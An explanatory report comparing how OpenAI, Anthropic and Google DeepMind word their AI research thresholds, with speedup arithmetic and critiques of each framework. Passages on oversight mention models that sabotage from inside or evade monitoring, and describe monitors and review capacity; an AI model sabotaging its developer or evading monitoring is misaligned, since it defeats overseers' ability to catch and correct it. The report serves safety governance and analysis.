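# AI research thresholds: what a model can do alone and how much it speeds up human researchers

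## The two quantities and how they differ

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, reading results and training models. AI models now do a growing part of this work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each publish a safety framework, a policy that links levels of model capability to safeguards, and developers can apply such levels to AI research. To do so, a company can measure what a model does without human help, or how much more a team gets done with the model than without it. The two measures often rise together, but a model can score high on one and low on the other.

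### What AI research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and putting together datasets. They run the experiments, which for a large training run involves spreading the job over many machines, watching for signs of failure and stepping in when something breaks. Then they analyse the results, which often suggest the next idea.

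AI has got further with carrying out research than with directing it. By May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company also found that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that someone else had specified, but it saw large gaps when Claude had to choose the goal. Humans still mostly decided which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, a skill that researchers call taste.

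### Thresholds and the worry behind them

A threshold is the level of capability at which a framework requires the developer to do something new, such as tighten security around the model or monitor its use inside the company more closely. Thresholds for biology and hacking concern harm that a model could help someone do directly. The risk from AI research is less direct. A better training method hurts nobody by itself, but developers worry about what much faster research would bring.

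*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better systems, which add to the workforce again. If the loop compressed years of progress into months, society would have less time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks or lost jobs. People would do less of the research, and could lose the opportunity and expertise to catch a model that misbehaves. A company or state with a long lead might also escape the checks that other institutions normally impose. Chan, Winter and colleagues think the loop could overcome obstacles such as diminishing returns and limited computing power, though they call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

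### Autonomy, uplift and progress

Autonomy here means the amount of research work that a model can complete without human help. An autonomy threshold specifies either that amount or the people whose work the model could take over. A low threshold might be a task that takes a person a day, or the job of one junior researcher. At the high end is "R&D automatability", which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI being able to make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost. The paper notes that a company may keep employing people after that because of regulation or slow adoption, so a model could have reached this level even if the company still has a full research staff.

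Uplift is how much more people get done, or how much faster they do it, with a model than without it or with an earlier one. Every uplift figure needs a baseline, which is the set of tools, date and conditions it is measured against. Suppose a team worked twice as fast with last year's model as it did without AI, and now works three times as fast with the newest model as it did without AI. The newest model's uplift is 3 measured against no AI and 1.5 measured against last year's model. An uplift threshold that doesn't state its baseline is therefore ambiguous.

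Even with a fixed baseline, "4x more productive" can mean different things. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview, and a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, separates several readings of that claim. On the serial reading, AI helps as much as if everyone at the company worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, but without AI. On the parallel reading, it helps as much as having four times as many similarly skilled staff without AI. A third reading covers only how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Speeding up the existing staff helps much more than increasing their number by the same factor. The post guesses, with low confidence, that the gain on the serial reading was about 1.55x.

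A progress threshold limits the speed of AI progress as a whole, which is a separate quantity because it also depends on computing power ("compute") for experiments and training. Redwood Research's rough conversion from serial uplift to overall progress holds compute for experiments fixed. Research on algorithms then speeds up by the uplift raised to the power 0.55, so an uplift of 4 makes it about 2.15 times as fast. This research accounts for perhaps two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the other third, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 5.3. The constants are guesses, and other plausible exponents change these results considerably.

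Progress can also speed up because of a larger staff or more compute, which makes it harder to infer from faster progress how much AI assistance helped. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the attribution to AI.

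Autonomy does not guarantee progress either. Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation of AI research may not produce self-sustaining acceleration if new ideas get harder to find or another input runs short.

### A formula for a team's speedup

Suppose a model lets a team do a share *s* of its work *k* times faster and makes no difference to the rest. Call the time for the whole job, before the model, 1. The part that the model does not touch still takes 1 − *s*. The other part used to take *s* and now takes *s*/*k*. Dividing the old time by the new gives

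speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With *s* = 0.6 and *k* = 10, the untouched work takes 0.4 of the original time and the accelerated work takes 0.06, for a total of 0.46. The team is therefore about 2.2 times as fast (1/0.46). If the model did its 60% instantly, the team would still be only 2.5 times as fast.

| Share of work the model speeds up (*s*) | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
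|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

A model therefore cannot double a team's speed, however fast it is, unless it helps with more than half of the team's work. Anyone assessing whether a laboratory is close to an uplift threshold of 2 should examine *s* at least as closely as *k*.

The formula holds for a fixed list of tasks, and *s* is the share of time those tasks took before the model arrived. In the example, the accelerated work fills only 13% of the team's time once the model is in use (0.06 out of 0.46). An evaluator who surveyed the team then and put 13% into the formula would get a speedup of 1.13 instead of 2.2. *s*/*k* must also include the time people spend instructing the model and checking its output. This time can be considerable, since Anthropic found that human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of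 code grew.

The formula also leaves out time spent waiting for experiments to finish. If the team in the example used to wait one week for every week it worked, those two weeks of work and waiting would shrink to 1.46, a calendar-time speedup of only 1.37. Waits can be long, and Chan, Winter and colleagues put the largest training runs at three months or more.

When a model speeds up one kind of work, people do more of it, which breaks the formula's remaining assumption that they keep doing the same mix of work. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) shows that if people divide their time sensibly, the gain in output lies between the formula's answer and *k*, depending on how well the accelerated work can substitute for the rest. For *s* = 0.6 and *k* = 10, the gain is between 2.2 and 10. A common middle assumption, that people keep dividing their hours as before, gives 10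 to the power 0.6, or about 4.

METR (2026), in a note on task switching, gives a smaller example. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The same work now takes six hours, an uplift of 1.33. But the engineer still spends four hours on code and now produces eight pull requests. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours, so the uplift is 1.5. The gain in value lies between the two figures. If AI instead cuts the time for a pull request to a fifth, the uplift is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones.

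The figure for new tasks is unreliable because it includes work that nobody would have bothered to do before. Anthropic describes 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The company also says this kind of work would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes had value but did not save the company four years of work.

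### High uplift from a model that cannot work alone

Suppose the earlier team, with *s* = 0.6 and *k* = 10, spends the other 40% of its work choosing problems, judging results and deciding what to try next. If an evaluator gives the model whole research projects and no human help, it fails every one, because each project includes some of that 40%, which the model cannot do. A test for full replacement of the research staff would correctly put the model far below the threshold, even though the team using it does 26 months of its former work in a year.

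The model may not be autonomous even on the 60%. A person could steer every step and still work ten times as fast, provided the steering is quick. With Redwood Research's constants, this team's uplift would make overall AI progress about 1.36 times as fast, or 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast with the other exponents the post gives as plausible. This speedup is well short of a doubling, but an autonomy threshold would not detect any of it.

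METR (2026) found a gap of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR still agreed that the risk from the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, though partly because of evidence that came out after the report.

### An autonomous model that adds little

A model that does everything an entry-level researcher does, alone and reliably, passes an autonomy test that uses that researcher as the standard. How much a laboratory gains from the model depends on what the laboratory was short of.

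A model that can do research alone may speed up a lab very little if the lab is short of compute. The lab's researchers already have more experiments than its computers can run, so the model's experiments help only to the extent that they are better than the ones they delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%. How far extra labour can make up for scarce compute is an open question, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the main attempt to measure it was inconclusive.

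A laboratory short of good ideas has a similar problem. Junior researchers mostly carry out work that others have specified, and once all the good ideas are being tested, additional junior researchers can only test worse ones. If junior-level work made up 15% of the laboratory's hours and the model did all of it instantly, the formula would give a speedup of only 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Anthropic reports having far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, so not every laboratory has this bottleneck.

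Autonomy depends mainly on the model and the software around it, so evaluators can test it outside a research lab. Uplift depends just as much on the researchers, their machines and their mix of work, so the same model can speed up research more at one company than at another.

### The choices, in order

Anyone who writes a threshold has to settle the following, and anyone who judges a developer's claim can look for the same answers.

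1. Which quantity the threshold limits: autonomy, uplift or overall progress. A developer that worries about pace and sets only an autonomy threshold will miss the team in the first case above.
2. Whom the model has to match. An entry-level researcher, a senior one and a whole research staff are very different standards.
3. How to test the model alone: on which tasks, with what tools and software, and with how much compute.
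4. What counts as uplift. This means a baseline with a date, a choice between speed on the old tasks and value produced, and a number.
5. How to measure that uplift, and whether the answer can arrive before release. If a trial with and without AI takes too long, the developer has to decide how far staff surveys and internal records can replace it.
6. What to do when the results conflict, including who decides and how much doubt is enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

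## How developers have worded their thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have worded their thresholds differently, and Anthropic has reworded its threshold several times since 2024. Whether a laboratory has crossed a threshold can depend on a single clause.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement". OpenAI defines self-improvement as a system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Each category has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during the development of a model that reaches Critical, even if it never plans to release it.

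A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This is an uplift threshold, with the mid-career engineer as the unit for measuring how much the staff gain. A model could reach it without replacing anyone or ever finishing a project alone. The baseline is tied to a specific year, which helps, but researchers in 2024 already had chatbots and coding assistants, so it is not a no-AI baseline. OpenAI sets no limit on what the model may cost to run.

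The definition also lacks a number, so two people at OpenAI could read it in good faith and test for quite different speedups. The speedup depends on how much work a researcher could delegate to such an assistant. If the assistant is as fast as the researcher and they work at the same time, delegating 30% of a job cuts the time to 70%, a speedup of about 1.4. Delegating half cuts the time in half, a speedup of 2. Delegating more than half doesn't help, because the researcher then waits for the assistant. So High plausibly means a speedup of between 1.4 and 2, or less once the time spent briefing the assistant and checking its work is counted.

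Critical means that the model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". This is an autonomy threshold, but OpenAI does not state whether the agent must beat a typical scientist or the best one, on which tasks, or at what cost.

The lagging indicator is a progress threshold. It applies if the model causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and if that pace lasts for several months. Wall-clock time includes waiting for experiments and training runs. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models. Its example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

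Fivefold progress requires much more uplift than High does. With Redwood Research's constants, multiplying overall progress by five takes an uplift of about 34, while doubling it takes 5.3. The fivefold figure would be about 19 if a new generation depended only on better algorithms and not on larger training runs. Nobody fitted those constants to such extremes, but even if research sped up in full proportion to uplift, a fivefold pace would need an uplift of 5, compared with 2 at most for High. A laboratory could therefore cross High and go through most of an acceleration before the lagging indicator applied.

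OpenAI's obligations at each level differ just as much. For High self-improvement, its table of safeguards lists only security controls, while for High in biology it also lists safeguards against misuse. If a model is rated High in any category, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough. OpenAI presents High as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical will require.

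### OpenAI's revisions and its rating of GPT-6.2

In April 2025 OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and autonomous replication (surviving and acquiring resources without help). Only self-improvement remained fully tracked, with thresholds. OpenAI separated it because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities is a distinct risk and because it is measured with different tests. A model can therefore be rated High for self-improvement based on how much it helps researchers, while its ability to act alone for long periods is assessed separately.

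OpenAI words its thresholds differently in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European AI law and places self-improvement under "loss of control". Tier 2 describes a model whose impact is broadly equivalent to that of an expert human carrying out complex, sustained tasks. Tier 3 describes one that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and works autonomously for extended periods. Both are autonomy thresholds with no date or cost limit, and both also include the ability to evade monitoring. On a literal reading, a model that could do all of OpenAI's research but could not evade monitoring would not meet Tier 3. OpenAI (2026) published this framework on 28 May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the latter's High and Critical levels matter more.

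Those levels may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The reasons concerned hacking. An unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and the forthcoming Astra model seemed close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework as the one the company applied.

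*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November finding that its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, meets the High level for self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it had deployed externally at that level, so GPT-6 Astra, the September flagship, had evidently fallen short. The word "externally" leaves open whether a model used only inside the company reached High earlier. This matters for an uplift threshold because OpenAI's researchers can benefit from a model long before its release.

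### Anthropic's revisions from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's first threshold was close to a pure test of autonomy, and its latest can be met by either autonomy or research progress. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records most of the steps in between.

In October 2024 the company added a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this into two levels. A model reached the lower level, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithmic efficiency, so the higher level was a progress threshold.

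The entry-level standard became hard to apply within a year. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but added that ruling the level out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it would have been required to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

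Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both levels. It dropped the entry-level researcher level but still covers the danger associated with it, a model sabotaging the company from inside, under a separate threshold. That threshold depends on how heavily people rely on AI systems, what the systems have access to, and whether they are capable of subterfuge.

For research itself, version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress, and in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, it tightened the wording again. The threshold is now met if Anthropic determines that either of two conditions is true.

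One developer's substitution threshold is met when its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of 5.

This autonomy threshold compares models with a whole research staff. "Would be able to" makes it a test of capability, so Anthropic could cross it without replacing anyone. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would count. This cost limit is much looser than the one in Cunningham and colleagues' "R&D automatability", which requires equal cost. The looser limit makes sense for a safety threshold because running costs tend to fall, and a model that is too expensive this year may be cheap the next. Anthropic does not specify whether the staff in the comparison use AI, which matters because staff using the newest model are harder to match than the same people using their 2023 tools.

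Anthropic's acceleration threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to the automation of research or engineering.

The word "expects" in Anthropic's threshold lets the company declare it met before any measurement shows the acceleration. The word "plausibly" means the company does not have to prove that AI caused the doubling, rather than a larger staff or more compute. OpenAI's lagging indicator is stricter on both points, since the model must already be "causing" the faster pace and must have done so for months.

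The baseline changed most between April and July. In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the rate of progress only with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. In version 3.4, the rate must also be double the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models. Suppose an index of AI capability used to rise by 10 points a year. New ideas have since become harder to find, so the index would now rise by 5 points a year without AI, but with AI it still rises by 10. That would count as a doubling under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4, which would require a rise of 20 points.

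Anthropic made the change with this kind of case in mind. It wants to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend will most likely stay steady. For the same reason, it changed the condition that the trend "could" lead to still greater acceleration to require that this "seems likely".

The reasoning is sound for a threshold about pace, but the acceleration test does not measure whether people can still catch a misbehaving model. The laboratory in the example owes half its progress to AI, so its people may already be losing that ability. The new baseline also requires a judgement about when AI contributions became "significant". If the chosen date is late, the baseline includes some AI-assisted progress, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

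Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. Its plans for models at this level include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its own AI development, and risk reports with at least one external reviewer. It has promised to delay development only in particular circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic's acceleration test is met at a lower multiple than OpenAI's, and the consequences are milder.

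### Why doubling productivity does not double progress

Anthropic explains in a footnote what it means by doubling the rate of progress. In its example, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these produce a 9-fold "effective scaleup", meaning the new model is as good as if the developer had used 9 times the compute with the old algorithms. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one. Because growth compounds, the effective scaleup is then 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

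If AI instead doubles every researcher's productivity, compute still only triples, since researchers do not make chips. At best, algorithmic progress becomes twice as fast, so efficiency improves 9-fold in the year. The combined gain is 3 × 9 = 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress.

The best case is unlikely because doubling effort seldom doubles results. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55, doubling productivity makes algorithmic progress about 1.46 times as fast. Efficiency then improves by a factor of 3^1.46, or about 5, and the total scaleup is about 15-fold, which amounts to 1.23 years of progress in one year.

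The sum also works backwards. To reach 81-fold while compute grows 3 times, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, three normal years' worth in one. With the same exponent this takes an uplift of about 7.4. (The 5.3 given earlier is lower because Redwood Research credits compute with a third of progress, where Anthropic's illustrative figures credit it with half.)

Under one reading of version 3.0, an uplift of 2 would have crossed the threshold, while the other reading required roughly 5 to 7. Anthropic described its April revision as mostly a clarification, which may be true of its intentions, but an outsider who had mistakenly tested against the lower figure would have reported that the threshold was crossed much too soon.

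### Google DeepMind's paired levels

Google DeepMind pairs the two kinds of threshold more explicitly. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 had an "uplift" level and an "autonomy" level for machine learning research, and in September 2025 the company renamed them "acceleration" and "automation".

"Acceleration" is a better name than the old label. A model reaches this level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The old label could have led someone to run a trial of researchers with and without AI, which would have measured how much more each researcher gets done rather than overall progress.

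A model reaches Google DeepMind's automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" most naturally means whichever team one picked, which makes the standard almost as demanding as Anthropic's standard of replacing its whole research staff. It could also mean that automating one team is enough, which could happen years earlier in a narrow speciality. The cost limit is also tighter than Anthropic's. A model that could replace every researcher at four times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

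### The wordings compared

| Threshold | What it concerns | Reference researcher | Baseline | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Uplift | Mid-career research engineer, one assisting each researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | Autonomy | A "superhuman" research scientist | None | None |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | Progress, 5 times as fast for several months | None | Pace in 2024 | None |
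| Anthropic, substitution (July 2026) | Autonomy | All its research scientists and engineers | None | Within a factor of 5 |
| Anthropic, acceleration (July 2026) | Progress, twice as fast | None | Expected pace without AI, and fastest extended pace without AI | None |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | Progress, substantially faster | None | Historical rates | None |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | Autonomy | Any Google team working on improving AI | None | Roughly comparable |

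Only OpenAI's High level is a true uplift threshold. The first case in the previous section was a team that becomes 2.2 times as fast with a model that cannot complete any project alone. If the team's pace without the model matches the 2024 pace, it is past High on any reasonable reading. It is far from Critical. It also misses both of Anthropic's tests, because the model cannot substitute for the staff and overall progress is only about 1.36 times as fast. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the result would depend on whether 1.36 times as fast counts as "substantially" faster.

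The other case was a model that does everything a junior researcher does, in a laboratory where this makes the work only 1.18 times as fast. Under Anthropic's 2025 wording, the model would have crossed AI R&D-4. It would not clearly cross any threshold in the table, although it might reach Google DeepMind's automation level if the laboratory had a team of only junior staff and automating one team were enough.

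### The case against OpenAI's Critical level

A May 2026 critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical level is triggered too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI itself certifies whether it has been reached.

The post estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the lagging indicator applied. That is roughly right, judging by OpenAI's own example, in which a generation that would have taken 20 weeks in 2024 takes four. Six months at that pace contain 6.5 generations, which would have taken 130 weeks, or two and a half years, in 2024. Reaching three years takes a little over seven months at the fivefold pace, or some credit for progress made while the pace was still building up. Six months of that progress would have happened anyway, so after six months the laboratory would be about two years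 ahead of where the 2024 pace would have put it. The delay is a serious flaw in a threshold that is supposed to halt development.

The leading indicator is meant to prevent this by being met earlier, but it gives little extra warning if a superhuman research scientist is what produces the fivefold pace. The High threshold is met sooner but requires much less of OpenAI. A simpler fix would be to borrow Anthropic's "observe or expect", which would let OpenAI act on a forecast without waiting for the fivefold pace to last for months.

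The complaint about measurement is partly right. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to judge whether two improvements are equivalent, or say how long "several months" is. The leading indicator has similar problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section of evaluations for High self-improvement but none for Critical, although its biology section has both.

A high multiple is easier to detect than a low one. METR's range for Anthropic, 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, is too wide to show whether the company has reached a doubling, but it is well below a fivefold pace. The post contrasts OpenAI's multiple of 5 with Anthropic's 2. A company that adopted the lower figure would reach the threshold sooner, but it would be harder to tell when it had done so.

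Letting developers judge whether their own models have reached a threshold is a separate problem from the wording. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 that no external evaluator had examined. Outside assessors would help with any threshold in the table, especially the vague ones, where the result depends on how the developer interprets a word like "superhuman" or "substantially".

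### Would a two-month time horizon work better?

The post proposes that OpenAI should instead halt when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, and that an independent body should decide when this has happened. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours.

The proposal has several advantages over the present text. It contains a number, an outside body can run the tests without access to a company's internal records, and the result doesn't depend on what the company calls a generation. It can also tolerate a good deal of measurement error. If time horizons double every four months, a measurement that is wrong by a factor of two moves the halt by four months, and one wrong by a factor of four moves it by eight. The existing indicator has a built-in delay of several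 months even when everyone measures perfectly.

The first difficulty is measuring a horizon that long. Evaluators need tasks that take people about two months, and they need to confirm how long people take. If they used 20 such tasks and had three people attempt each, the human attempts alone would take 120 person-months, or ten years of skilled work. They could instead ask experts to estimate the times, or extrapolate from shorter tasks, but then the judgment of whether a model had reached the threshold would depend on a guess. The tasks also need a clear way to score success, which two-month research projects often lack because part of the work is finding out what would count as a result.

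Even a perfect measurement would cover only autonomy. The proposed threshold could miss the team that works 2.2 times as fast, and it could impose a costly halt on a laboratory so short of compute that a model with a two-month horizon barely speeds it up. The post does not derive its two-month figure from a rate of progress, so nobody can tell whether it falls before or after the point at which AI research speeds up dangerously. The proposal also sets no cost limit, so a model that needed very expensive computing for each task would count the same as a cheap one.

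A two-month horizon would therefore work better as a trigger for closer examination than as the line at which development stops. When a model passed it, the developer would have to let outsiders measure uplift and the pace of progress inside the company, then decide whether to halt based on the results. OpenAI could add such a threshold between High and Critical, where its framework currently has none. Anthropic already acknowledges in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

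## Why a boost to human teams can be dangerous before full autonomy

If a developer's only threshold for AI research is a model that can replace its whole research staff, it has no obligation to act while the model merely makes that staff faster. METR raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The argument for an earlier threshold is that rapid progress is dangerous whoever does the research, and that a model used inside a company speeds up all its researchers, whose faster work then improves the next model. Meanwhile, people's capacity to check the work grows more slowly than the work itself. A threshold set at full replacement would therefore take effect only after much of the acceleration had happened.

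### Testing the argument

Suppose a government needs 18 months to prepare for a new hacking capability that is two years away. If AI research doubles in speed, the capability arrives in one year and the government is six months late. The delay is the same whether AI did the research alone or 1,000 people did it with good tools. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call this problem adaptation lag in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They noted that the British and American government institutes tested models only before external release, so rapid progress inside a company could leave the institutes unprepared. A boost to human teams can therefore cause the same harm from speed as full autonomy, although the risk of sabotage depends heavily on who did the work.

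The second step is nearly right. In January 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents, which are models that write and run code on their own. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The boost was uneven, since the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. But it reached most of the staff in only seven months, without OpenAI having to hire anyone.

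To illustrate the third step, suppose a model makes a share of the research work ten times faster, and that share grows in stages. Each stage lasts until the laboratory has made as much progress as it would normally make in six months. The table uses the formula for a team's speedup and Redwood Research's rough conversion from uplift to overall progress.

| Share of work the model speeds up | Team's speedup | Overall pace of progress | Length of stage |
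|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 5.3 months |
| 60% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 months |
| 80% | 3.6 | 1.7 | 3.6 months |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 months |
| 100% | 10 | 2.7 | 2.2 months |

At the normal pace, the four stages before full automation would take 24 months. In this scenario they take about 16, because the gains from each stage make the next one arrive sooner. A trigger set at full replacement would apply only after society had lost eight months of preparation time and about 60% of the increase in pace had already happened.

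The same numbers also support an autonomy trigger. Automating the last tenth of the work raises the pace from 2 to 2.7, more than any earlier stage adds, because the people doing that tenth were holding up everything else. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that this gives companies a growing incentive to take people out of the process, and they cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. High uplift is therefore dangerous partly because it makes full autonomy more attractive.

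The example is invented, but a similar shift has begun. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. "Led" means that agents did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised and approved the results. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, so a replacement trigger would have given no warning of the change.

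Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing them at that rate would take nearly two years. These figures cover only dedicated safety review. Researchers also read much of what their own agents produce, and at OpenAI people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But a researcher who wants a result mainly checks whether the task succeeded, and could easily miss a subtle flaw that didn't affect the result.

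### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Someone has oversight of the research to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by checking outputs for errors. They distinguish both quantities from oversight *capacity*, which is the expertise, staff time and tools available. A company may have this capacity but not use it, because oversight costs money and slows research down.

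Suppose a team's output needs 200 hours of review a week but gets 180, a shortfall of 20 hours. A model then triples the output without changing the error rate, so the team needs 600 hours of review. If people use some of the time they save to double their reviewing to 360 hours, the shortfall grows to 240 hours, twelve times what it was. If they spend all the saved time on new experiments, the shortfall grows to 420 hours.

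An automated reviewer could close the gap. If it reliably handled half of the 600 hours, people would need to cover only 300, which is less than the 360 they can manage. Anthropic already has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. According to a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, leaving the rest for people or other tools to find. An AI reviewer may also miss the same kinds of bugs as the AI that wrote the code.

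Partial automation can narrow the gap in other ways. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not accept. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes than people.

Models may produce results that people struggle to understand. Researchers who stop writing code can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot an error, and they may give agents instructions without watching what the agents do. Faster progress also makes each decision matter more, because the next model may be a much bigger advance than the last one.

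Hours of review therefore measure the gap only roughly. A better measure is the share of AI-written work that has defects, broken down by how closely people checked it. A company can also plant flaws and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray feeds. Pistillo and colleagues found such tests for AI monitors, but no published test of the human reviewers.

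### What 25 researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

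In 18 interviews, researchers said that automated research would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only six raised the concentration of power. The interviewers had asked about systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, so these worries also covered systems short of full autonomy. Seventeen researchers expected AI to assist people first and gradually progress to working alone.

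The researchers interviewed disagreed about how far the acceleration would go. Researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen interviews, though only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had an inside view as sceptical predictions failed. Sceptics replied that these companies attract believers and gain from exaggeration. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

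Half of the 20 researchers with a clear view on deployment expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The main reasons to keep them internal were to avoid helping competitors and to save compute, and the main reason to release them was revenue. OpenAI has since released a model that it rates High for self-improvement, so revenue seems to outweigh the reasons for secrecy for now.

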